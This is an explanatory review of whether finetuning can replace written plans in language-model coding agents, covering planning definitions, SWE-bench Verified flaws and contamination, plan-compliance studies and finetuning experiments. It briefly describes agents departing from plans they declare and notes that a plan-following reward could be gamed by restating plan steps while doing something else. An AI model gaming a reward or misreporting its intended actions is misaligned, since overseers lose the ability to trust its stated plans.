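# Implicit and explicit planning in language-model agents: can finetuning replace written plans?

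## What counts as a plan in a language-model agent, and what does "implicit" mean?

A language-model agent is a large language model (a program trained to continue text) that runs in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until it finishes the task. People use such agents for tasks that take many steps, such as repairing software, searching the web and playing text-based games. Some agents write a plan before they start, while others go straight to the first action, and whatever foresight they have comes from training. Researchers call the second approach implicit planning, though they mean several different things by it. Some now ask whether finetuning, the further training of an existing model, can make the written plan unnecessary. This matters because written plans take time and computation, but they also help people oversee an agent, since a person can read a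 plan and cannot simply read a model's parameters.

### How an agent runs

The model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. To produce each token, the network runs one forward pass, which processes all the text so far through a fixed number of layers. The new token is then added to the text for the next pass. One pass allows only a limited amount of computation. When a task needs more, the model can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, and use it in later passes.

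The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies instructions and tools, runs the loop and decides when it ends. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, compared four scaffolds. Claude Code and OpenCode include a separate planning phase, OpenHands spreads planning through its working cycle, and mini-swe-agent is about a hundred lines of code that give the model little more than a command line. All four run the same basic loop of action and observation. The full record of one run is its trajectory.

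Finetuning comes in two main forms. In supervised finetuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example outputs, such as trajectories in which another agent repaired a bug. These examples may contain plans for the model to copy. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A reward for a working repair does not specify how the model should produce it.

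### One bug, with a plan and without

Suppose an agent receives a Python library's code and a user's report that the library misreads some dates. A sensible plan has four steps: find the fault, reproduce it with a small failing test, patch the code, and test the patch. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) found much the same sequence in the standing instructions of several widely used scaffolds. So a developer can write one plan for every bug, or the model can write a plan for this bug before working on the code.

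Either way the plan is advice. Nothing in the loop forces the next action to match it, and as Liu and colleagues point out, its influence may fade as file contents and error messages fill the context. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, give a compact way to write this down. At step *t* the agent makes a choice *d*, which is 1 if it writes a new plan and 0 if it keeps the old one:

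*pₜ* = new plan if *dₜ* = 1, and *pₜ* = *pₜ₋₁* if *dₜ* = 0.

The agent then chooses its action based on the context and *pₜ*. On this account, a plan is text that persists beyond the step in which the agent wrote it and influences several later actions.

Without a written plan, the agent has only the scaffold's instruction to fix the bug. It searches for the date function, opens a file, changes a line, runs a test and stops. Its actions might be identical to those of the agent with the plan, but its context never contained a list of the steps ahead.

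Many agents work somewhere between these two. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets a model write "thoughts" among its actions. Formally, it adds any string of language to the set of possible actions. A thought adds to the context that later actions depend on but has no effect on the outside world. In the date example, the agent might write that the error message points to the parser, and then open the parser's file. With Google's PaLM-540B model, thoughts plus actions did slightly better than actions alone on two question-answering tests (27.4% against 25.7% on HotpotQA, 60.9% against 58.9% on Fever). Chain of thought without actions scored 29.4% on HotpotQA, slightly better than ReAct, and 56.3% on Fever.

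Although ReAct's loop became standard, researchers dispute how much of its success comes from the reasoning. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed its performance in decision tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game, to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand. If that is right, the written thoughts contributed less than they seemed to.

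Researchers also disagree on whether ReAct counts as planning. Paglieri and colleagues treat it as an "always-plan" strategy, which seems too generous. Some thoughts in Yao and colleagues' examples are plans that break a goal into steps, but others only extract a fact from the last observation. In their longer decision tasks, the thoughts were also sparse, and the model chose when to write one. It is more useful to judge the text by its content and call it an explicit plan if it sets out several future steps before the agent takes them. "Open the parser's file, write a failing test, then fix the month handling" is an explicit plan by this definition, while "Open the parser's file" is not.

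### What "implicit" refers to

In its plainest use, "implicit" describes the instructions an agent receives. Sypherd and Belle (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems*, call planning implicit when the model keeps choosing the immediate next step "without ever eliciting a plan". They add that this approach relies on the model holding an internal plan and revealing it a step at a time. Completing a task does not confirm this assumption, since an agent can also succeed through a series of good local choices.

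Sypherd and Belle apply the label "implicit" more broadly still, to a model that writes a plan and carries it out within a single output. By the standard above, that plan is explicit, because anyone can read it. They use "implicit" to mean that the model gets no feedback between planning and acting.

Thangarajah and colleagues use "implicit planning" for regularities in how an agent divides the work, when it stops exploring and starts editing, in what order it calls its tools, and what it does after a failure. These regularities are planning conventions, and an observer can count them in the agent's trajectory. An agent that nearly always writes a failing test before it edits anything has a convention, whether or not anyone told it to do so.

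Latent planning happens inside the network. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and studied how the models chose between "a" and "an", which depends on a word not yet produced. In the larger models, they found internal activity that represented "accountant" and made the model more likely to output "an". They require this causal link because being able to predict a future word from a model's activity is weak evidence of planning. For example, the future outputs of a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6 are predictable even though it isn't planning them.

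That is planning about one word ahead. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent training, uses the heading "implicit chain of thought" for a much larger goal, in which the model would do all its planning in its hidden activity instead of in lengthy text. Evidence for the "accountant" effect shouldn't count as evidence for planning on that scale. A four-stage software repair can take dozens of actions, and results come back from outside the model after each one.

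The bug example shows how easily these things come apart:

- An agent with no plan and no useful training might open files at random and edit the first suspicious line. It has received no request for a plan, so its planning is implicit in Sypherd and Belle's sense, yet it shows no settled conventions worth the name.
- An agent with strong conventions may also have a written plan in front of it. If its habit is to patch first and the plan says to reproduce the bug first, the two will conflict.
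- A convention need not involve latent planning. The agent may run a test after every edit because an edit has just appeared in its context, and in its training data tests followed edits. While it was making the edit, nothing inside the network had to represent the test to come.
- Latent planning can occur in the middle of an explicit plan. An agent that writes "the cause is an indexing error" may have settled on "indexing" before it wrote "an".

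When a study reports that an agent "plans implicitly", the phrase alone doesn't show what kind of evidence the study has. The evidence might be a missing instruction to plan, a pattern in the agent's trajectory, or a measurement inside the network.

### Two meanings of "replace"

The claim that finetuning replaces written plans is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that the finetuned agent, with no plan in its context, scores as well on some set of tasks as an agent that has one. It can also mean that the computation that used to run through the written plan now runs inside the network. Equal scores may be enough for someone who only wants bugs fixed cheaply, but anyone who wants to know what the agent will do next needs to know about the computation.

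Internalisation, the general name for training a model to do without written steps what it formerly did with them, has a precise definition that helps here. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, start from a model with parameters θ and a slow procedure *P* that calls it many times, such as writing a chain of thought of *T* tokens and then keeping only the last one as the answer. A model with new parameters θ′ internalises the procedure if two conditions hold:

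1. *h*θ′(*x*) = *P*(*h*θ)(*x*) for every input *x*, so that the new model gives the same answer as the slow procedure.
2. The new model takes less time on every input. In the chain-of-thought case it needs one forward pass where the old one needed *T*.

The first condition constrains the model's answers but not how it reaches them. Suppose a model must add 25 numbers, with the total wrapping round to zero at seven. With written steps, it adds one number at a time and writes down each subtotal. A network that answers in a single pass could also add the numbers one at a time, across its layers. Or it could add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in about five rounds. Both methods give the same answer, but with pairwise addition the written subtotals may never appear in the network. Tsilivis and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of parameters, wide networks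 internalised such tasks more reliably than deep ones, which is some evidence against the idea that each layer carries out one written step.

Agent experiments provide much less evidence than this definition requires. They usually report Pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves on a single attempt. An agent that writes a plan and one that doesn't can have the same Pass@1 but solve different tasks. Even if they solve the same tasks, the agent without a written plan may have learned better editing habits or to recognise a kind of bug common in its training data, rather than to plan implicitly. Thangarajah and colleagues, who finetuned coding agents on planning examples, acknowledge that Pass@1 measures planning only indirectly and that some of their gains could come from better execution.

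The written plan may also have had little effect in the first place. If an agent ignored its plan all along, deleting the plan won't lower its score, even though no planning has moved into the network. The dispute over ReAct raises this concern, and so does a finding in *Internalizing the Future* (2026), which trained agents to write out predictions of what their actions would lead to. Training on the format alone taught them to write text that looked like foresight, but their predictions were not reliable. A written plan is therefore weak evidence of planning, and an equal score without one is weak evidence that the planning now happens inside the network. To establish the second meaning of "replace", researchers have to examine the network, and preferably change something there and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

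Researchers working on game programs faced this problem decades ago, in a setting where planning was easy to define. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it reached and carried the best obtainable score back to the current position. It could then store that score. When a later three-move search ended on a stored position whose score already reflected three moves of search, the program in effect looked six moves ahead while searching only three. Samuel's program used a scoring formula and a memory of positions. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) presented in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, instead used a neural network. At each move, a search of 1,600 simulated continuations produced better move probabilities than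 the network's first guess, and training then moved the network's guess closer to the search result. After 40 days of training, the researchers tested the network without search. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the earlier version that had beaten the European champion with search. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. (A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about three games in four.) Training had put much of the search's benefit into the network, but the program still played far better with search. The ratings don't show whether the network had learned anything like a search, since it was trained only to match the search's results.

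### The test behind many of the scores

Much of the evidence on coding agents comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues from 12 open-source Python projects, each with a known human fix. The agent receives the issue description and the code from before the fix. It never sees the tests that decide its score. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others check that the rest of the program still works. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older one and discard those that were faulty.

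On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that the test no longer usefully measured frontier models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Engineers audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features nobody had asked for. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the whole set, and the audit did not cover the problems that o3 did solve consistently. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", records an earlier estimate of 5 to 10%.

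The other reason was contamination. OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, which means those tasks were in its training data. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but then withdrew that advice too, because it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the newer test's tasks are broken.

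Tests that reject correct patches tend to lower an agent's score both with and without a written plan, so comparing the two conditions on the same model is still somewhat informative. Contamination is a worse problem, because an agent that remembers the fix doesn't need a plan. In one task from the Django web framework, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly specify, and GPT-5.2's chain of thought shows it recalling the parameter from Django's later history. Such an agent could score just as well without a written plan, even if no planning had moved into its parameters. OpenAI's probes covered three frontier models, so they don't show how much of the benchmark the smaller open models in many planning experiments have seen.

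## What do agents do with a written plan, and what do they do without one?

Comparing an agent with and without a written plan is informative only if the plan affects what the agent does. Liu and colleagues tested this on 21,120 trajectories from SWE-agent, an open scaffold for repairing software. Its standing instructions contain a short plan, which the researchers could edit or delete. They ran it with four models, none of them near the current frontier: GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter model specialised in coding.

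The standard plan has the same four steps as the plan for the date bug, here called navigation, reproduction, patching and validation. The study used this plan unchanged, no plan at all, and six variations:

- the plan without reproduction
- the plan without validation
- the plan with runs of the repository's existing tests added at the start and end
- the plan with a written summary of the changes added at the end
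- the plan with patching moved ahead of reproduction
- the standard plan, inserted again every five steps as a reminder

The agents worked on 497 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 31 from SWE-bench Pro. The researchers ran the standard plan three times to see how much results vary by chance. The total of 21,120 runs is consistent with one run per issue and model in each of the other settings (528 issues × 4 models × 10 runs).

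### How the study scores compliance

A program labels each action in a trajectory with a phase. Writing or running new tests counts as reproduction before the agent's first edit to the code, and as validation after it. Running tests that were already in the repository counts as neither. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the program's.

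The compliance score combines three numbers, each at most 1:

- *Coverage* is the share of the plan's phases that appear at least once.
- *Order* looks at when each phase first appears. It is the size of the largest set of phases whose first appearances follow the plan's order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- *Fidelity* is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the trajectory together. It falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan leaves out.

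The score is their geometric mean:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In two of the paper's examples, the agents failed to fix their bugs. The first agent spent steps 1 to 4 on a test to reproduce the bug, then began navigation at step 5, patching at step 8 and validation at step 10. Three of the four phases are in the right order (steps 1, 8 and 10), so the score is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91. The second agent read code for three steps, made one edit and submitted it. It covered half the phases, so it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

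These scores are generous for two rather bad runs. If an agent carries out all four phases in order but also runs the repository's existing tests, its fidelity falls to 4/5 and its score to about 0.93, even though Liu and colleagues consider running existing tests good practice. That is barely higher than the score of the agent that began testing before it had read anything. The score is best read as a measure of how much a run resembles the plan. An agent that learned the same routine in training could score highly without using the plan.

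### What changes when the plan is removed

All four models solved fewer issues without the plan, but the size of the drop and the models' behavior varied a lot. The last column of this table counts issues that a model solved without the plan but not with it. The smaller figure in each pair includes only issues on which all three runs with the standard plan had the same outcome.

| Model | Behaviour with the standard plan | Behaviour with no plan | Loss of success | Solved only without the plan |
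|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | All four phases in order, plus other work | Mostly the same four phases | Small | 28, of which 16 stable |
| GPT-5 mini | Often skips reproduction, mainly on easier issues | Similar, often without reproduction | Small | 34, of which 4 stable |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Little work outside the plan, but omits or reorders phases | Mostly navigates and patches | Larger | 23, of which 4 stable |
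| DeepSeek-R1 | Lowest compliance of the four | Mostly navigates and patches | Largest | 11, of which 7 stable |

Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already have planning conventions close to the written plan, so their performance drops little without it. Performance drops more for the DeepSeek models, which lack similar conventions. This is roughly what we would expect if finetuning could replace a written plan, but the study compares four finished models, so it can't show which part of their training caused the difference.

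DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least, yet its performance fell most without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that a plan can guide an agent's reasoning even when the agent follows it poorly. A simpler possible explanation is that the plan keeps the agent working longer. The DeepSeek models' trajectories were already much shorter than the other two models'. Without the plan, they became even simpler, and the agents often settled on a patch too early.

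The agent solved some issues only without the plan. Reproducing a bug is hard, and in the cases the researchers inspected, the agent following the plan had written a faulty test, then repeatedly revised its patch to try to pass it. Without the plan, the same model skipped reproduction and wrote a correct patch. The researchers find this both interesting and alarming, because a model that can fix a bug without reproducing it may have seen the fix in training.

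Chance could also account for many of these cases. Across the three runs with the standard plan, GPT-5 mini had the same outcome every time on 401 of the 497 issues, and DeepSeek-R1 on only 287. Counting only these stable issues reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model solves a certain issue one time in ten, with or without a plan. It then has a 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 7%, chance of failing three times with the plan and succeeding once without it. Among a hundred such issues, there would be about seven where having no plan appeared to help.

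Stronger models may depend less on written workflows. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. In this data, SWE-agent's instructions are about 350 characters long, while OpenHands' are 5,602 characters long and describe eight phases. OpenHands' resolution rate was 19.4 percentage points higher than SWE-agent's with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 3.8 points higher with Claude 4 Sonnet. The two scaffolds also have different tools, so the instructions may explain only part of either gap.

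Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that most agents don't change how they begin from task to task. Claude 3 Opus started editing at once on every task, while Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands waited until about the tenth step. This may not conflict with the finding that GPT-5 mini adapts to difficulty, because Mehtiyev and Assunção measured complexity by the number of lines in the fix, which their own results suggest is a poor guide to difficulty. All 19 agents failed on 12 issues whose fixes were short and simple.

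### Incomplete plans, extra phases and reminders

Liu and colleagues found that an incomplete plan can do more harm than no plan. When they deleted only the reproduction phase from the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini solved notably fewer issues. Both models reproduced bugs less consistently with this shortened plan than with no plan. Without a plan, they followed their own conventions, which include reproducing bugs, and the shortened plan partly suppressed that habit.

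Removing the validation phase greatly reduced GPT-5 mini's performance, because the model relies on that phase to catch and correct bad patches. DeepSeek-V3 rarely validates without instructions to do so, and its performance fell only slightly.

DeepSeek-R1's results under the edited plans are much harder to interpret. Without the reproduction phase, it wrote malformed tool calls on 349 issues, and the scaffold, unable to parse them, eventually ended the runs. Adding a harmless summary at the end produced the same failure on 413 issues. Liu and colleagues speculate that the model's training with reinforcement learning is the cause. These runs provide little evidence about planning, so the evidence against incomplete plans comes mainly from the other models.

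Extra phases generally helped little. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran existing tests without being told to, and the instruction made little difference. DeepSeek-V3 got worse with the instruction. Running the whole test suite early filled its context with long output, and the agent turned to problems with the test environment instead of finding the bug. Asking for a summary at the end changed little for any model except DeepSeek-R1.

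Agents can also follow convention instead of the written plan. When the plan put patching before reproduction, Devstral-small still reproduced bugs first. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to patching and solved 196 issues, up from 191 with the standard plan. Its success rate on the stable issues hardly changed (38.3% with the standard plan, 38% with the reordered one), so the extra five were probably luck.

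Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved success for all four models. That fits the idea that a plan's influence fades as the context fills up, but reminders raised the compliance score only for DeepSeek-V3. The score may be too coarse to detect the benefit. Liu and colleagues report that reminders kept agents from drifting into irrelevant work, such as exploring unrelated directories, but such work is still scored as navigation.

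On SWE-bench Pro, which is harder and probably less contaminated, compliance fell by 13% on average. Agents gave up early on reproducing bugs. The DeepSeek models in particular alternated between navigating and patching without reaching validation. Liu and colleagues think this suggests the general four-phase plan is not detailed enough for harder problems.

This part of the study uses only 31 of the benchmark's 266 Python issues. The models solved almost none of the 266, so the researchers kept those that at least one model had solved with the standard plan. The sample is therefore a poor basis for comparing success rates, because the standard plan had already worked at least once on every issue in it. The fall in compliance is more credible, because the selection did not depend on how closely agents followed the plan.

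### Does following the plan bring success?

In runs that used the standard plan, the link between compliance and success varies by model. Devstral-small's successful runs complied with the plan more than its failed ones, and the difference is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.00001). DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker (p = 0.032, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four models). For DeepSeek-V3, the difference was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.60). For GPT-5 mini, failed runs complied slightly more than successful ones, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.285).

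Thangarajah and colleagues cite an earlier version of this study, with 16,991 trajectories, for the much stronger claim that plan quality and adherence are "the primary drivers of resolution rate". The current results don't support that claim, and the choice of model seems to matter far more. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, changing only the model inside SWE-agent raised its success rate from 15.1% to 66.6%.

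Even the significant correlations are hard to interpret, because the difficulty of an issue affects both compliance and success. An agent that can't find a bug may never reach validation, so it both fails the issue and scores badly on compliance. GPT-5 mini, by contrast, skips reproduction on easy issues. It follows the plan more closely on hard ones, which it is also more likely to fail, so its close compliance is partly a sign that the issue was hard.

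The correlation between run length and success can mislead, because it depends on which runs are compared. For each of the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by between 14% and 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same issue, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. This second comparison has its own confound, since better agents may work for longer. Liu and colleagues' correlation resembles the first comparison, because it comes from one model tested across many issues.

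*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares repeated attempts by the same agent at the same issue. Across 147,002 runs, outcomes clustered strongly by issue, with an intraclass correlation between 0.71 and 0.82 (at 1, every attempt at an issue would end the same way). The researchers trained several predictors on early behaviour in each run, such as which files the agent had read and whether it had edited code or run tests. The predictors had some success at ranking runs across different issues, but mostly because they detected which issues were easy. Given a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue, they did no better than chance at telling which was which. The study measured early behaviour, not compliance with a plan, so it leaves open whether later phases such as validation make a difference.

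Deleting the plan is a better test because the same model faces the same issues with and without it, so difficulty can't explain the gap in success. The drop in success for all four models is the study's best evidence that written plans help. But the test measures the effect of giving an agent a plan, which can differ from the effect of following one, as DeepSeek-R1 illustrates.

### Plans the agent writes itself

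SWE-agent's developers wrote its plan, which is the same for every bug. An agent might follow a plan more closely if it wrote the plan itself for the specific task. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three newer models on coding, web and household tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, only 12% to 25% of runs carried out all the steps of the agent's own plan in order, even though the count allowed extra actions between steps.

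Agents were less likely to follow longer plans. In ALFWorld, the text game of household tasks, they followed between 37% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven. These measurements are much less reliable than Liu and colleagues', because matching written steps to actions takes judgement. On a sample of 100 runs, the automatic checker agreed only modestly with two human annotators, who agreed no better with each other. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but agents probably do often depart from their own plans.

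Oota and colleagues also built versions of the agent in which software enforces the plan. One carries out a fixed list of steps with no revision. Another is hierarchical: an orchestrator splits the task into subgoals and hands them to workers. These are the shares of SWE-bench Verified issues that each version solved:

| Model | No plan | Own plan, as advice | Fixed plan, enforced | Hierarchical plan, enforced |
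|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.7% | 12.6% | 24.7% | 29.0% |

Writing a plan and merely keeping it in the context helped one model and had no effect on the other two. Enforcing a fixed plan helped the two weaker models a great deal, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash performed about the same as it did with no plan. The hierarchical version did best throughout. Its advantage can't all come from following the plan, since dividing work among separate workers changes much else about how the agent operates.

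This appears to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that a plan offered only as advice helped all four of their models. The results probably differ because the plans come from different sources. A plan written by developers can supply a phase that the model would otherwise skip, whereas a model's own plan contains only what the model could already generate. Thangarajah and colleagues found that plans from a stronger model can help much more. A plan can also look good and be of little use. In ALFWorld, another model's ratings of plan quality were almost unrelated to success, with correlations no larger than 0.18.

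### Training models to follow plans

Liu and colleagues recommend finetuning models to follow whatever plan they receive, instead of teaching them plans for particular tasks. One reason is overfitting. Models that have learned a workflow tend to repeat it when the instructions differ, as Devstral-small did with the reordered plan, and they may do badly on tasks that need a different one. The other reason is contamination, since a model that has partly memorised the answers can appear to have learned a sound way of working. They suspect this of Devstral-small, which often produced correct patches even when its plan had no validation phase.

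This recommendation is untested because the study trained no models, and some of the study's results count against it. Devstral-small was probably right to ignore the reordered plan. GPT-5 mini did badly when its plan lacked validation, and a model that followed plans more closely would presumably do even worse when its developers left something out. Oota and colleagues' results also suggest leaving the model as it is and having the scaffold enforce the plan instead.

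*Plan Before Search* (2026) is one example of what training for plan-following might look like. It trains search agents by reinforcement learning, mainly with a reward for correct answers. When an answer earns nothing, the agent can still earn a smaller reward for a correctly formatted trajectory and for reasoning that matches its plan. The match is the average word overlap between each plan step and the reasoning the agent writes when it reaches that step. Any overlap above a set threshold earns the full plan reward, so that the agent gains nothing more by copying the plan word for word. But the plan reward still depends on what the agent writes, so an agent could earn it by restating each step in similar words and then search for something else.

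## Can finetuning on planning examples replace the written plan?

*Plan Before Search* trains an agent to act on the plans it writes. A developer who wants to avoid writing plans might instead train the agent on examples of planning until it works as well without a written plan. Thangarajah and colleagues ran the most direct test of this idea so far. They measured how much a written plan helped one coding model, finetuned the model on another model's planning, and measured its performance again with and without a plan.

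Most open training data for coding agents comes from runs in OpenHands, and models finetuned on it score lower under other scaffolds. Thangarajah and colleagues suspected that this was because the models had learned OpenHands' way of planning. If they were right, finetuning can teach a model to plan, and the training examples determine how it plans.

### Swapping the model behind a scaffold

The study's main scaffold, Claude Code, is closed-source and works with Anthropic's models. At each step it sends the model a request and receives a reply containing text or a tool call. DCAS (Decoupling CLI Agent Scaffolding, where CLI means command-line interface) intercepts each request, translates it into the format another model expects, and translates that model's reply back. Claude Code runs unmodified, with its usual instructions and tools, while the other model chooses the actions. DCAS also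 records the requests and replies, so the same setup can produce trajectories for training.

The method doesn't work with every scaffold. OpenAI's Codex CLI froze after 10 to 18 exchanges and never produced a patch, so the researchers left it out.

They tested and later finetuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Unlike reasoning models, it does not write a long chain of thought before acting. The results may therefore not carry over to models that can plan at length in their chain of thought without being asked.

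### Whose plan helps most?

Before finetuning, Thangarajah and colleagues compared several sources of plans on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In the no-plan condition, the 30B model received the issue and a request to fix it. In the self-plan condition, it first wrote a repair plan of at most eight steps without changing any code, then received the plan with an instruction to follow it. In the remaining conditions, a stronger model wrote the plan and the 30B model carried it out.

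The 30B model solved 42.8% of the tasks with no plan and 48.2% when it wrote its own plan. Plans from Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger open model, raised the score to 49.2%. Plans from Claude Opus 4.5 raised it to 54.2% or 56.0%, depending on whether Claude Code could hand small jobs to other models, and plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised it to 57.8% either way.

The study reports one score per condition, with no error bars. For a model that solves about half of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so two scores need to differ by more than roughly 6 points for the difference to be clearly more than chance.

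That threshold is somewhat too strict, because all the conditions used the same tasks, and a paired comparison on the same questions can detect smaller differences (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, 2025). If two conditions disagreed on a quarter of the tasks, for example, the threshold would fall to about 4.4 points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran each agent, unchanged, ten times on SWE-bench Verified and found that the standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points, ranging from 0.7 to 1.8. At the typical value, two single runs need to differ by about 4.2 points for the difference to stand out from this variation.

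The 15-point gain from Sonnet's plans and their 8.6-point lead over the 480B model's plans hold up by any of these standards. The 5.4-point gain from the model's own plans is probably real, though it passes only the looser thresholds. The 480B model's one-point advantage over the 30B model as a planner could easily be luck. Sonnet's lead over Opus, only 1.8 to 3.6 points, could easily be luck too, though Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Opus's plans may assume reasoning that a 30B model can't manage, or that Sonnet's style may suit Claude Code better.

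They attribute the 15 points "solely to plan quality", because the scaffold and the model doing the repair stayed the same. But the planner also had up to 500 turns to explore the code before writing the plan, on top of the 100 turns that every condition allowed for the repair. Thangarajah and colleagues point out that the planner couldn't edit code, so the extra turns gave no extra attempts at a repair. Still, finding the fault is a large part of fixing a bug, and Sonnet's plan can contain its diagnosis. The plan could also contain an answer Sonnet remembered from training. OpenAI's probes found that Opus 4.5 had seen some of these tasks in training, but they didn't cover Sonnet 4.5.

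A good control would be a plan with no useful content. Chong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation*, tried this on a different task, the repeated rewriting of programs for graphics processors. They froze each program partway through rewriting, so that every condition started from the same code, and replaced the plan with a fixed template of the same length. Strong models did about as well with the template, but weaker ones did worse, which suggests that the weaker models had been using the plan's content.

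In the same experiments, separate plans written without feedback from debugging and profiling tools led to worse results than no separate plan. Basing plans on feedback about other programs hurt every model. However, plans from stronger models helped weaker ones, including Qwen3-Coder-30B. These results support the claim that a plan's content matters. They also suggest that much of a plan's value lies in what the planner has learned about the code, which the 500 turns of exploration would provide.

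### Training on 576 successful runs

To make training data, Thangarajah and colleagues ran Claude Code with GLM-4.7, a strong open model. They gave it issues from a collection of about 5,000 that excludes the SWE-bench Verified tasks. GLM-4.7 wrote a plan for each issue and then carried it out. The researchers kept the 576 runs that produced a working patch and split them into single-turn examples.

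From these runs they built two training sets. PlanOnly has the 14,162 examples from the planning phases. Plan+Exec has those and the examples from the execution phases, 36,259 in all, so it also shows an agent working from a plan. (That makes it a small step towards the plan-following training that Liu and colleagues recommend.) They finetuned a separate copy of the 30B model on each set. These are the shares of tasks that each copy solved, with the original model for comparison:

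| Scaffold | Model | No plan | Own plan | Benefit of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.0.76 (used for training) | Original | 42.8% | 48.2% | +5.4 |
| | PlanOnly | 53.8% | 53.2% | −0.6 |
| | Plan+Exec | 52.8% | 55.8% | +3.0 |
| Claude Code 2.1.73 (newer) | Plan+Exec | 54.6% | 57.2% | +2.6 |
| OpenCode | Original | 46.0% | 47.4% | +1.4 |
| | Plan+Exec | 47.6% | 49.4% | +1.8 |
| mini-swe-agent | Original | 35.4% | 37.2% | +1.8 |
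| | Plan+Exec | 39.2% | 42.4% | +3.2 |

Under the Claude Code version used for training, both copies gained 10 or 11 points with no plan, far more than chance would produce. Without a plan, they also scored 4.6 and 5.6 points higher than the original model did with its own plan. So finetuning probably did replace the model's own written plan on this scaffold, in the weaker sense of "replace" where only the score counts. It also came close to replacing Sonnet's plans. PlanOnly scored 4 points below the 57.8% that the original model reached with them, a gap that could be due to chance.

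Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that both copies improved without a plan because both training sets taught Claude Code's planning conventions. In their view, only the Plan+Exec copy benefited from writing a plan because only that training set taught the model to use one.

This explanation depends on the difference between a 3.0-point gain and a 0.6-point loss, which combines four noisy scores. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the 3.6-point difference has a standard deviation of about 3 points. By the method that Bjarnason and colleagues use, around six runs of each condition would usually be enough to detect a difference of this size. Results from the other scaffolds can't help test the explanation, because Thangarajah and colleagues tested only the Plan+Exec copy on them.

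### What a written plan still adds

If finetuning makes written plans unnecessary, their benefit should shrink towards zero. The benefit fell from 5.4 points to 3.0 on Claude Code, but rose from 1.4 to 1.8 on OpenCode and from 1.8 to 3.2 on mini-swe-agent. Thangarajah and colleagues write that "the gap between no-plan and self-plan widens after fine-tuning" and take this as confirmation that the model mainly learned to plan. In their own results, however, the gap narrowed on Claude Code, the scaffold on which they trained the model.

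None of the three changes is large enough to be reliable. Averaged over the three scaffolds, a written plan added 2.9 points before finetuning and 2.7 after, so there is little sign that finetuning changed the plan's effect. The larger gains highlighted in the study (13.0 points on Claude Code, 3.4 on OpenCode and 7.0 on mini-swe-agent) come from comparing the finetuned model with a plan to the original model without one, so they include the effects of both training and the plan.

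A wider gap would be little help to someone who wants to stop writing plans, because it would mean that training had made the model better at using written plans, so leaving them out would hurt performance more.

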